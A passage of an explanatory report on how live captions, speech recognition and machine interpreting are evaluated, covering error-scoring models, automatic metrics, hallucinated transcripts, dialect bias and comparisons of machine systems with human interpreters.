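In the table, the missing date counts as a minor error. All three weighted measures rank the condensed caption first and the reversed caption last, but their penalties differ. MEEC gives the same penalty for omitting a key message as for reversing it, whereas NTR penalizes false information twice as heavily as a lost idea. In MEEC, five missing list items also carry the same penalty as one reversed instruction. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* recommends reporting the types of error along with the total, because an omission leaves listeners with less information, while a distortion can mislead them without warning.

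Converting penalties into a score out of 100 hides still more. Slator, a language-industry research company, had 28 linguists grade translated captions from five meeting products. DeepL makes two of the products and hosts the report on its website, and its products came first, so the method is more useful here than the ranking. Each error carried a penalty of 1, 3 or 5 points depending on severity, halved for style, grammar and spelling. Slator then divided the average penalty per segment by 24, the highest total it considered possible, and subtracted the result from 1. Google Meet scored 87 out of 100 on this scale even though 21% of its segments failed, mostly because a caption lost or distorted what the speaker had said. The scale is generous because a product could score zero only by making the worst possible error of every type in every segment.

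### Questions and claims

Another approach is to test what a reader can learn from the output. An evaluator writes questions about the original conversation, and a person or a language model answers them from the output alone:

Score = correct answers / questions

Suppose the questions are which van the customer wants, whether she may drive it today, and when she can start driving it. A reader can get all three answers from the condensed caption, two from the undated caption, and only the first from the reversed caption. If the evaluator instead asks which van she wants, whether the garage has looked at it, and which day the mechanic mentioned, the reversed caption gets full marks. The method catches an error only if a question covers the part that went wrong. When a language model answers the questions, it may also guess an answer that isn't in the output, which makes the output look better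 than it is.

Summaries need two scores, one for what they contain and one for what they leave out. For the first, an evaluator or a language model splits the summary into single claims and looks for each one in the transcript:

Precision = supported claims / all claims in the summary

This can't detect omissions, because it examines only what is in the summary. The second score starts from a list of points that a good summary should contain:

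Coverage = listed points that appear in the summary / all listed points

For the garage call, the list might have three points: the customer wants the white van today, the garage has looked at it, and she should not drive it before Friday. A note reading "Customer wants to collect the white van today" has 100% precision and 33% coverage. A note that includes all three points but invents a promise to replace the brake pads has 75% precision and 100% coverage. The first note ranks higher on precision alone even though it is nearly useless, and ranking by coverage alone puts the second first despite an invented promise that could cause a dispute over the bill.

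Both scores also rely on the transcript being correct. If the transcript omits the "not", a note advising the customer to drive the van before Friday counts as fully supported. Someone has to check the recording to catch that error.

### Automatic metrics

Trained raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use automatic metrics. One of the oldest, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation that a person wrote earlier. Downie and Moorkens (2026) explain in *What do the metrics mean?* that developers first wanted such scores to tell them quickly whether a change had improved their own system. BLEU is flawed as a general measure of quality because a sentence has many correct translations and no set of references contains them all. It also has the same weakness as word error rate, since a translation missing only "not" still shares most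 of its word sequences with the reference.

Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on translations that people have rated. The network compares a new translation with a reference translation and predicts the rating a person would give it. Quality estimation predicts the rating from only the original and the new translation, so it is the only kind of automatic metric that could work during a live conversation, when no reference translation exists yet. With either method, the user typically gets a number and no explanation of what went wrong.

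Researchers test a metric by how closely its scores correlate with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means the two are unrelated. In *Barriers to Effective Evaluation of Simultaneous Interpretation*, Wein and colleagues (2024) found that scores from MetricX and COMET had correlations of about 0.6 with human ratings of how much meaning interpreters had kept. They suspected that the metrics scored interpreters lower for condensing what was said.

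To test this, Wein and colleagues took machine translations of Italian speeches from the European Parliament and had a language model shorten them. The average MetricX score fell from 0.735 to 0.682, and shortened sentences no longer than a quarter of the reference averaged 0.546. When the language model reworded the translations instead, the score rose slightly to 0.759, so the metric seems to penalize brevity more than unfamiliar wording. But the researchers could not guarantee that the shortened sentences kept all their meaning, so some of the lower scores may reflect lost meaning.

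The human ratings in this study had a similar problem, because full marks for meaning required every nuance, and raters were told to take off one grade even if an output lacked only inessential content. They gave less than full marks to 350 of 590 interpreted sentences, compared with 133 of the machine translations, but some of those 350 may have been good condensations. The machine also had an easier job, since it translated from a written transcript with no time pressure. Further training MetricX on some of the study's ratings raised its correlation with the raters from about 0.62 to 0.70, which suggests that a metric can learn some of what people expect from interpreting.

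Automatic coverage scores can also count an interpreter's condensing as omission. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* reports that Pan and Seeber (2026) gave this caution about their own measure, on which machine systems covered more segments of the original than professional interpreters did. They had calibrated their metrics on experts' ratings of the interpreters, but no expert rated the machine output, so it is unclear whether the metrics work equally well on machine errors.

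A metric can also penalize omissions too little. *An Automatic Quality Metric for Evaluating Simultaneous Interpretation* (2024) describes one that weights all words equally, so it can miss a critical omission when enough of the other words match. The paper suggests giving more weight to important content words. In a test that focused on long segments, the metric's scores did not correlate with human judgment.

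*Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment of simultaneous interpreting* (Wang and Wang) compares several automatic methods with two experienced raters. It uses recordings of 12 students interpreting the same speech from English into Mandarin, cut into one-minute pieces. Scores from a GPT language model working from transcripts had a correlation of 0.66 with the human scores. BLASER, a metric that compares recordings of the original speech and the interpretation directly, without a transcript, reached 0.63. A combination of methods accounted for about 47% of the variation in the human scores. That may be good enough to track average quality over many conversations, but it is not enough to tell whether one particular minute is safe to act on.

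Even a high correlation between metrics and human ratings can be less impressive than it looks. Downie and Moorkens note that people and metrics agree more when the people have to fill in highly structured rating forms. They suspect the forms make people judge more like machines, leaving out the social purpose of the conversation. Listeners also define quality differently. Downie and Moorkens cite a study of a philosophy conference where every client ranked fidelity to the original meaning first, but no two agreed on what that was.

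Machines already match or exceed human interpreters on some automatic scores. Sperber and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining gap in users' experience comes largely from things the benchmarks don't measure, such as awareness of the situation and good recovery from errors.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also list individual errors, as a human rater does. *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o on Polish interpretations of short English talks. Two people had already scored the interpretations with the NTR model. The first trials covered omissions and measured agreement with the human list using F1, which combines the share of flagged errors that were on the human list with the share of the human list that ChatGPT-4o flagged. ChatGPT-4o scored between 0.72 and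 0.90. The two human evaluators, compared with each other on 100 sentences, scored 0.86.

ChatGPT-4o did much worse when the researchers repeated the task on more texts. Across the three talks, it found on average 40%, 35% and 48% of the omissions that human annotators had marked, and for one interpretation it found none. When the researchers uploaded a single file with 40 pairs of texts, it rewrote some passages and deleted others. A customized version with detailed instructions and examples matched 60% of the human annotations on its first text, but it also got worse on later texts. One interpreter had replaced type 2 diabetes with a vague mention of a "risk group". ChatGPT-4o wrote that the error had no severity and that the interpretation stated the health risk correctly.

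Much of this looks like difficulty with files and repeated instructions rather than with Polish. The human benchmark was also imperfect, because the evaluators were newly trained and occasionally missed errors that the model found. The overlap figures don't count these in the model's favor. ChatGPT-4o is several generations old, so these results are poor evidence of what current models can do. But a newer model would still need to pass the same test over dozens of texts, because ChatGPT-4o also looked good at first.

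*Neural network models vs. MT evaluation metrics* (2026) is more favorable to pre-trained neural networks as judges of consecutive interpreting. It recommends them for low-stakes assessments, and as a supplement to human scoring when there is a lot of material.

### How far human raters agree

All these tests treat human judgment as the standard, so it matters how closely people agree. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker report that in a two-year project by Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, annotators' scores under the NER model differed by only 0.1%. On this scale, 0.1% is one critical error in every 1,000 words, so two annotators could be that close and still disagree about whether a caption had reversed somebody's meaning. Annotators can also reach similar totals by marking different errors, so Korybski and colleagues compared the errors themselves.

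The two raters in *Machine interpreting competitiveness* first scored five human interpretations independently. Their agreement on meaning was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but with so few interpretations the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to nearly 1. For the quality of the Chinese, the plausible range was 0.27 to nearly 1. The raters then scored everything else together and settled disagreements by discussion. This probably catches some careless mistakes, but the final scores don't show how often the raters disagreed.

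Raters may also be harsher on an output if they know a machine produced it. To prevent this, the study removed the systems' names and mixed five machine outputs with five transcripts of human interpreters for each speech. Machine output was still easier to recognize in the spontaneous interview, where it was weaker, so any prejudice against machines would have made the difference between prepared and spontaneous speech look larger. The study's author was also one of the two raters, and both raters knew some of the interpreters. Wein and colleagues removed small hesitations such as "uhm" before showing raters the interpretations, because they would have revealed which version came from a person. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes something real listeners would have heard.

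### What a final transcript leaves out

Most of these methods score written text, even when the listener heard speech. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* tested whether this affected its scores by having raters mark 20 human performances from both transcripts and audio. The results were very similar, which suggests that raters can judge content from text. The study deliberately did not score fluency or voice, which a transcript cannot show.

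A transcript also doesn't show when the words arrived. Researchers measure delay separately, but *Better Late Than Never* (2025) finds that the usual formulas can be misleading about which systems are faster. The paper tests these formulas on systems from an annual competition in simultaneous speech translation and proposes a new formula. The NTR model leaves delay out of its scoring formula, but evaluators consider it in the written assessment and can reject accurate subtitles for being too late.

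A final transcript also hides the rewriting of live captions. In one of Slator's examples, a caption translated from Korean first read "the fourth quarter ended about 10 days", then "the fourth quarter is now about 10 days", and finally "the fourth quarter ended about 10 days ago". Slator measured this by recording the screen, extracting about ten images per second and using software to read the text in each. It calls the share of images in which the caption had changed "churn":

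Churn = images with a changed caption / all images with captions × 100

Average churn for the five products ranged from about 11% to 25%. At ten images per second, 25% means two or three changes every second. Most of these may be harmless, because the count includes new words appearing at the end of a sentence, as they are meant to in live captions. It also includes punctuation changes, so a new comma, which a reader would barely notice, counts as much as a change from "ended" to "is now", which could badly mislead them.

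Slator's linguists graded only the final captions, and *Machine interpreting competitiveness* used the last text on the screen. Suppose a system first shows the garage's customer "You should drive it before Friday" and two seconds later corrects it to "You should not drive it before Friday". Both studies would score that caption as correct, even if she had already looked away to tell her driver.

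## Tests of automatic transcription

Most errors in a transcript start with something a speaker said, but a speech recognizer can also produce a sentence when nobody has spoken. A deaf reader who sees that sentence on the screen has no reason to doubt it. Recognizers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others, and they often tidy up speech that they have recognized correctly.

### Sentences nobody said

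Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022 and that anyone can download, pairs an encoder with a decoder, as Meet's translation model does. The decoder predicts each piece of text from the sound and from the words before it. Clear speech largely determines the text, but silence or the hum of a fan provides almost no information about what to write, so the decoder produces whatever words usually follow one another. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that the decoder has no way to write "silence". It can only stop, which it does badly because it was trained to write fluent text.

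*Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that speech and noise are easy to separate in the internal state of Whisper's decoder, even though Whisper writes confident text for both. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for the point where a transcript loses its connection to the sound. They skipped the last encoder stage in two recognizers designed differently from Whisper. Nearly every transcript changed, but the new text was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they assessed was a fluent invention. Losing the connection to the sound may be necessary for a recognizer to invent a sentence, but it doesn't explain where the sentence comes from.

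In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran the first large outside test of Whisper. They took 13,140 short clips from interviews with Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They sent the clips to OpenAI's service in April 2023 and again in May, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. In one clip the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter the first time and one about dipping sticks in egg wash the second.

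The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since their method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs. They judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because Whisper had added violence, a false name or a medical condition. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Pauses may explain part of this difference: 41% of the time in the aphasia clips contained no voice, compared with 15% in the others. When the researchers reran the 187 clips in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12.

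They found no invented text in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they compared the services only on the 187 clips where Whisper had failed, so they could not have found clips where only a competitor failed. Newer tests show that the problem is general. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's product, tested four recognizers from other developers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, on recordings of noise. Each produced text for at least a quarter of the recordings.

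How often speech recognizers invent text depends mostly on the audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) used standard test recordings, while *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) included a noisier set of phone calls. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) chose hard material for *HALAS* by picking the clips of calls between company executives and investors on which seven open recognizers disagreed most. They paid annotators to mark transcribed text that matched nothing in the audio.

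| Audio | Recognizers | Share with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English test recordings | Six recent models | About 0.01% | *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* |
| Test recordings that mix languages | The same six | 0.3–1.8% | *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* |
| Phone calls | Two speech models | Up to 20% | *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* |
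| Investor calls, hardest clips | Seven open models | 21–44% | Barański and colleagues |
| Noise without speech | Four models | 25–36% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Silence | Whisper large-v3 | 62% | Zolkepli |
| Music | Whisper large-v3 | 97% | Zolkepli |

Standard test recordings contain almost nothing but speech, so they give a recognizer few chances to invent speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips that made a recognizer repeat itself at length or write words where a separate detector found no speech. This happened in 0.41% of clips from podcasts and online videos cut to contain speech, and in 55% of uncut clips from online videos. It happened in about 3% of clips from recorded meetings, which are the closest of these sources to a live call. Many products run a speech detector before the recognizer, which should lower the rate, though it won't catch a sentence invented in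 the middle of real speech.

Results for the same model also vary between test sets. For Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 40%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 87% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Results also depend on what counts as text. Zolkepli's figure for silence rises from 62% to 100% if a stray full stop is counted.

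Much of the invented text is short. In the investor calls, the ten phrases each model invented most often made up 55% of its inventions on average, and "you", "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common. Short inventions can still do harm, and six of the seven recognizers invented "yes". If a customer asks whether the van is safe and the mechanic silently looks for the paperwork, she could take a caption reading "Yes" for his answer. A language model rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severe even for recognizers that mostly added harmless fillers. Some inventions appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6%, so a low error rate doesn't rule them out.

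One remedy is to train the recognizer on noise paired with an empty transcript. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper trained partly on such material. This model wrote words for 17% of silent clips, compared with about 60% for standard Whisper. But it had become less likely to write anything, including real speech. When clips contained Whisper's stock phrases, it recovered only 41% of the phrases, compared with about 70% for standard Whisper, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli got better results by adding synthetic voices speaking the stock phrases to the training data. The best resulting model wrote words for 2% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without a voice.

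### Accents, dialects and speech disorders

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank reliably over the four years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

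These gaps are worst cases by design, so the recognizers did better on most accents in the recordings. But many of the recordings are of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. Some of the latest recognizers still had a gap of about 10 points on read sentences and 20 on unscripted speech.

A newer model can also be much worse for a particular group. On one set of sentences from speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, a Meta model built to cover more than 1,000 languages had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper. A caption service wouldn't necessarily have switched between these two models, but its engineers could miss a similar increase in errors if they checked only standard accents. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 tests that developers had published for these recognizers, and only 12 accounted for accent diversity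 at all.

In the United States, much of the research concerns African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar and pronunciation. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison in which services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all made more errors for African American speakers than for white speakers. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined which features of the dialect cause errors. They ran five recognizers on 10,036 stretches of interview speech, and the recognizers got between 28% and 56% of the words wrong. All five were small or old, and some of the recordings date from the 1960s, so a current product should do better. The study also had no comparison group of other speakers.

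The study compared two features of African American English. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", which raised the word error rate by 10 to 14 points. A strict count treats it as an error when a recognizer supplies the missing word, but that cannot explain the whole increase, because the omission also made errors more likely on other words in the sentence. Speakers also often shorten the end of a word, saying "tes'" for "test", as speakers of many other varieties do. This mostly affected the recognition of that word. Larger or better-trained models made fewer mistakes overall, but they were not consistently less affected by either feature.

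Aphasia, a speech disorder, often makes typing hard too, so people who have it may depend on transcription more than most. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. The best service got 12% of words wrong for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the others. The worst got 17% and 9% wrong.

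Across the six services, the average error rate was 12% for the mildest type of aphasia and 31% for the most severe. Whisper ranked third on the mildest type and last on the most severe, so someone choosing a service by its overall ranking could choose badly. The transcripts date from October 2023, and the companies have since replaced some of these models. The exact rates are therefore out of date, but the advice to test each group separately still applies.

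### The right words under the wrong name

All of these tests used one voice at a time. Barański and colleagues discarded clips in which people talked over one another, and Mei and colleagues left out interviews with more than one interviewee. Meetings are harder to transcribe because when several people share a microphone, the software has to separate their voices and identify who said what. If each person joins from a separate device, the service can usually take each speaker's name from their account.

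Suppose the garage's customer and the mechanic are talking about a tow truck, and this is the correct transcript:

- Customer: "Who is paying for the tow?"
- Mechanic: "I can't promise anything."
- Customer: "Fine, I'll pay for it."

If the software attributes the last line to the mechanic, the transcript shows the garage agreeing to pay. Every word is right, so the word error rate is still zero. A hearing participant would know who said it, but a deaf participant or someone reading the transcript later might not.

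A fair test of meeting transcription would count a correct word attributed to the wrong speaker as an error. It would also report errors in short turns separately, because a "yes" or "I agree" has little effect on the overall error rate but may be the most important thing anyone said.

### When captions edit the speaker

Some differences between speech and captions come from rules about how text should look. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) lists the options for translating unusual language in social media posts. A translator can turn it into standard language, copy it unchanged, find an equivalent in the other language, leave it out or censor it. A captioner has the same options except for the equivalent in another language. Nishimwe and colleagues compared four collections of translated posts and found that the rules differed widely.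 The two most different collections agreed on only 5 of 12 types of unusual language.

Commercial recognizers also differ in how they handle fillers and repeated words. In the October 2023 test, most of the six services removed "um" and similar fillers, but Amazon's kept them. Most kept repeated words, while Whisper sometimes dropped them. These differences affected which service appeared more accurate. Whisper scored better than Amazon when Mei and colleagues left the transcripts almost verbatim, but worse when they removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions before scoring.

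Removing "um" from a transcript rarely changes what a reader concludes, but removing a self-correction can. If a customer says "I paid, well, I think I paid, in March", a careful edit gives "I think I paid in March". A heavier edit gives "I paid in March", which hides her doubt from the reader.

Swearing raises the same problem. In all four collections, translators translated open swearing as swearing in the other language. Nishimwe and colleagues included censorship in their list because they expected software to do it, and in one of their examples a swear word for bungling something becomes "made a mistake". A milder word like this hides the fact that the speaker swore, which asterisks in a caption would at least show.

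If the host of a meeting turns the filter on for everyone, a deaf participant reads a politer conversation than their hearing colleagues hear. Letting each reader control the filter on their own screen would avoid this.

### Dialect turned into standard English

Standardizing a dialect can change facts as well as style. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, while "he is working" would normally mean that he is working now. Mojarad and Tang, citing an earlier study, give the example that a speech recognizer may turn "be comin'" into "became", which changes a habit into a finished event.

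*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit published in July, tested whether six language models that anyone can download prefer standard English. The researchers had another model translate 17,479 Twitter posts into standard American English, then split each original and its translation into a beginning and an ending. Given either beginning, each model had to choose between the two endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

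The results on the full set were more mixed than that example. Most models chose the standard ending more often, even after a beginning in African American English. Phi-4 did so 60% of the time. But Gemma-3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to chance after either kind of beginning. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the endings. By this measure, all six favored standard English after both kinds of beginning, most strongly when the dialect text contained double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

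In another test, the models labeled each post as positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the effect of translation mistakes, the researchers kept only posts that received the same label after translation into standard English and back. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts received a different label in standard English. A mediator that judges a speaker's mood from a transcript could therefore judge the same remark differently if the transcript put it into standard English.

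This is indirect evidence about live captions, because the posts are written and the researchers tested no speech recognizer. They tested how models continue a sentence, not how they transcribe or tidy one, so "silently correct" in the title claims more than the experiment showed. Standard spellings are also more common in the text that models learn from, which makes them more probable almost anywhere. But a recognizer's decoder relies on the same kind of probability when the sound is unclear, and some services may use a language model to clean up their transcripts. The audit gives a good reason to test those services on recordings of African American English, with speakers of the dialect checking whether the captions preserve the meaning of what was said.

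The researchers reduced this preference by adjusting the models' internal numbers while they ran, which raised the share of matching dialect endings by 18 to 24 percentage points. Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which was which, and judged the adjusted version the better dialect match in 73% of cases. The adjusted models still chose the standard ending between a third and half of the time.

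### Clean or verbatim

The main argument for clean captions is that they are easier to read. Captions move at the speed of speech, so every "um" and false start leaves less time to read the words that matter. The standard scoring models for subtitles reflect this by not penalizing the removal of hesitations.

Some speakers also prefer transcripts that clean up their speech. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of the same sentence, from fully verbatim to one with no fillers, fragments or repetitions. All six chose the cleanest, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and said it came closest to what they had meant to say. Some thought the fuller versions could be useful in speech therapy as a record of progress. A doctor assessing someone's speech may also need them.

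Six people from one support group are a small sample, and they were judging captions of their own kind of speech. Deaf readers have a different interest. When a caption leaves out a speaker's hesitations, hearing people can still hear them, so deaf readers get less of the conversation. The missing words may also be evidence in a dispute, as a witness's hesitations are in court.

The speaker and the reader can therefore want different captions of the same sentence. For everyday calls, it seems reasonable to show a clean version by default, provided that it keeps every expression of doubt and the reader can switch to the full wording. People in the aphasia group also asked for a choice. But switching can't restore words that the recognizer left out while transcribing, as Whisper sometimes did with repeated words.

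## Tests of machine interpreting against professionals

How a machine compares with a professional interpreter depends heavily on how the speaker is talking. In the most detailed comparison so far, one commercial system made fewer errors of meaning than most of the human interpreters when a politician read a prepared speech, but more than most of them when a chief executive answered questions in an interview.

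### One speech and one interview

For *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Yuanyuan Ding of the Middlebury Institute in California tested five products that translate English speech into Chinese: Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. Ding chose finished products that were available to any user and showed both an English transcript and a Chinese translation, which ruled out Google's and OpenAI's systems at the time. The tests ran on 26 and 27 February 2026. Earlier that month, 14 professionals, with ten years' experience on average, and 12 advanced students had interpreted the same recordings.

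The prepared speech was one on AI that Rishi Sunak gave as British prime minister in October 2023. The interview was with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Ding slowed both recordings by 10% and cut each into two parts of about seven minutes. The interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived. In half of the human performances of each part, the interpreter could see live English captions.

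The table shows the errors of meaning in each part, with one major error counting as much as five minor ones. The number in brackets shows how many of the 26 people the system beat. Ding labeled the products with random letters and did not reveal which was which.

| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (average) | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
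| Students (average) | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| System B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| System E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| System C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| System D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| System A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |

System B beat 22 people on the first part of the speech and 21 on the second, but only 3 and 6 on the two parts of the interview. Of the 14 professionals, it beat 10 and 9 on the speech and only 1 on each part of the interview. System E did better than System B on the second part of the interview, where it beat 10 people, although 8 of them were students.

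System B made at least twice as many errors on the interview as on the speech, while the professionals made fewer on the interview. A speech read aloud usually packs more into each sentence than spontaneous talk does, which strains a human interpreter's memory. In conversation, people repeat themselves and trail off, which gives a good interpreter time to catch up. The three better systems, including B, all did worse on the interview than on the speech. The two weakest, A and D, made fewer errors on the interview but still finished behind every human.

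Professionals also produced better Chinese, scoring higher on average than any system on all four parts. The best system outscored 11 of the 26 people on each part of the speech but none on the interview, where most systems copied the speaker's repetitions and false starts into Chinese.

Two recordings are too few to show that preparation made the difference, especially since the speech and the interview also differed in speaker, speed and number of people talking. Sunak's speech had been public for more than two years, so the models may have learned from its text, whereas the interview was about a month old. Ding ran each system only once, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs. Ding was also one of the two raters. The recordings had native speakers with standard accents, which probably helped the machines.

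The interview is probably the better guide to everyday conversation. It is also closer to interpreters' normal work, since 13 of the 14 professionals told Ding that about half or more of their usual work was unscripted.

### Machines distort, people omit

People and machines with similar totals made different mistakes. On the second part of the speech, System B's total was 7.0, close to the eight best people's average of 6.0. It made four major errors of meaning and nine minor shifts of meaning, while those people averaged 1.2 and 2.4. But it dropped no minor details, while the people dropped about ten each, many of them items in lists. When Sunak listed the growth, the jobs and the change that AI would bring, interpreters often lost at least one of the three, but the best systems generally kept them all.

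The contrast between systems and people was sharper in the interview. In its first part, the three best systems averaged 11 major errors of meaning and left out one key message between them. The four people with the nearest totals averaged about six such errors, but each left out five or six key messages.

Amodei spoke of the constant "march" of progress in AI, which four of the five systems, but none of the human interpreters, translated as the month of March. When he mentioned "engineering leads" at his company, System E transcribed "leads" as "leaks", and its Chinese output described a leak of engineering information and included a question about who had done it. When the guest said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer answered "Not at all", System B merged the two turns and translated them as thanks to the host for not making the guest attend in person.

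Ding considers distortions the greater risk for listeners but did not test this. Omissions can be just as hard to notice and can also be dangerous, such as the skipped questions about drug allergies in Flores and colleagues' clinic recordings. Not every omission in Ding's test was skillful, either. On the second part of the speech, the eight best people lost an average of 1.5 key messages, and the eight weakest lost an average of nine.

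After the blind scoring, the raters checked whether each major machine error followed a mistake in the English transcript on the system's screen. These recognition mistakes accounted for 63% to 88% of each system's major errors on the speech. On the interview, they accounted for 94% and 83% in the two weakest systems, but 18% in System B and 27% in System C. System B made one major error that did not come from recognition on the second part of the speech, and nine such errors on the first part of the interview.

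Better speech recognition would therefore fix most of System B's serious errors on the speech but few of those on the interview. Many of the errors it wouldn't fix resembled "march", where the system recognized the sound but chose a meaning that didn't fit the context. These shares are estimates, because a system may not translate from the transcript it displays.

Ioannidis (2026), in *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, found a similar split in translation from English to Greek. The study compared the official Greek interpretation of about 17 minutes of European Parliament speeches from November 2025 with the output of DeepL, a text translator, working from automatic transcripts of the English. Omissions made up 31 of the interpreter's 49 errors and none of DeepL's 28. The similar rates of major errors mentioned earlier are based on only four by the interpreter and three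 by DeepL, so one different judgment could have made the counts equal.

DeepL mistranslated the Court of Justice of the European Union as the General Audit Office because of a mistake in the transcript. It also replaced "the rule of law" with a term that means good governance. The speaker said that the European Commission had "failed to take" action, which DeepL translated into Greek as "did not take", losing much of the reproach. The interpreter reduced a passage about the police agency Europol's powers over migrant smuggling and human trafficking online to a remark about strengthening activities on social media.

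How Ioannidis classified errors explains part of this split. DeepL dropped "dizzying" from "a dizzying array" of violations, which Ioannidis treated as a loss of force rather than an omission. The interpreter thanked the Commission for being there "at least", voicing a criticism that the speaker had only implied, and Ioannidis treated this as skilled adaptation. An American court interpreter who added those words would have broken the rules. Ioannidis was the only annotator, so nobody else tested these choices.

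### A live lecture in Warsaw

*Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of machine interpreting at a live event. In June 2025, a bilingual academic at the University of Warsaw introduced a lecture in Polish, spoke for 40 minutes in English without a script, and then took questions in Polish. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two final-year students and two commercial systems interpreted the event as it happened. The companies behind the systems helped set them up and asked to stay anonymous.

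Two evaluators counted the errors in three excerpts totaling about 2,070 words. The accredited interpreters made 11 errors and the students 27, while the two systems made 53 and 51. The order was the same in every excerpt, whether the interpreting was into Polish or English.

At one point the lecturer began a quotation wrongly, said "sorry" and restarted with the claim that the Pacific "is our ocean". The accredited interpreters gave only the corrected version. One system's Polish output said that America was sorry and asked listeners to go around the Pacific. The other system's output kept only the word "one" from the sentence. Elsewhere, the lecturer told of a Japanese woman who kills herself after losing her child. One system changed her into a man halfway through, and the other began the sentence by reading a punctuation mark aloud as "Dot".

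The evaluators also noted where an interpretation improved on the original, for instance by tidying up a false start. The human teams did this ten times as often as the machines. Such changes would count against an interpreter in court, but few listeners at a public lecture would mind them.

In the totals, a grammar slip counts as much as a reversed meaning, though a larger proportion of the machines' errors were serious. The evaluators reviewed one transcript at a time and apparently knew whose it was, which may have made them stricter with the machines. There were only two accredited interpreters, so the result also depends on how good they were. But the machines made almost five times as many errors as the interpreters, which seems too large a difference to come from strict marking alone.

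### Ninety interpretations at the World Health Organization

The harshest assessment comes from the World Health Organization's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025). WHO departments had asked whether AI could keep meetings multilingual when money was short. WHO's own interpreters tested Wordly, a company that sells AI interpreting for meetings, on 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly. They chose three speeches in each of WHO's six official languages and had Wordly interpret each into the other five, for a total of 90 interpretations.

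Graders gave each segment of one or two sentences a 1 for good, 0.5 for poor or 0 for unacceptable, and set the pass mark at 75%. Scores averaged 46% and ranged from 5% to 83%. Only one of the 90 interpretations passed, that of an Australian speech from English into French. Graders also listed "reputational risks", meaning errors that could expose a speaker to ridicule, offend a country or disrupt the meeting. Every interpretation contained at least one such error, including the one that passed, and one interpretation contained nine.

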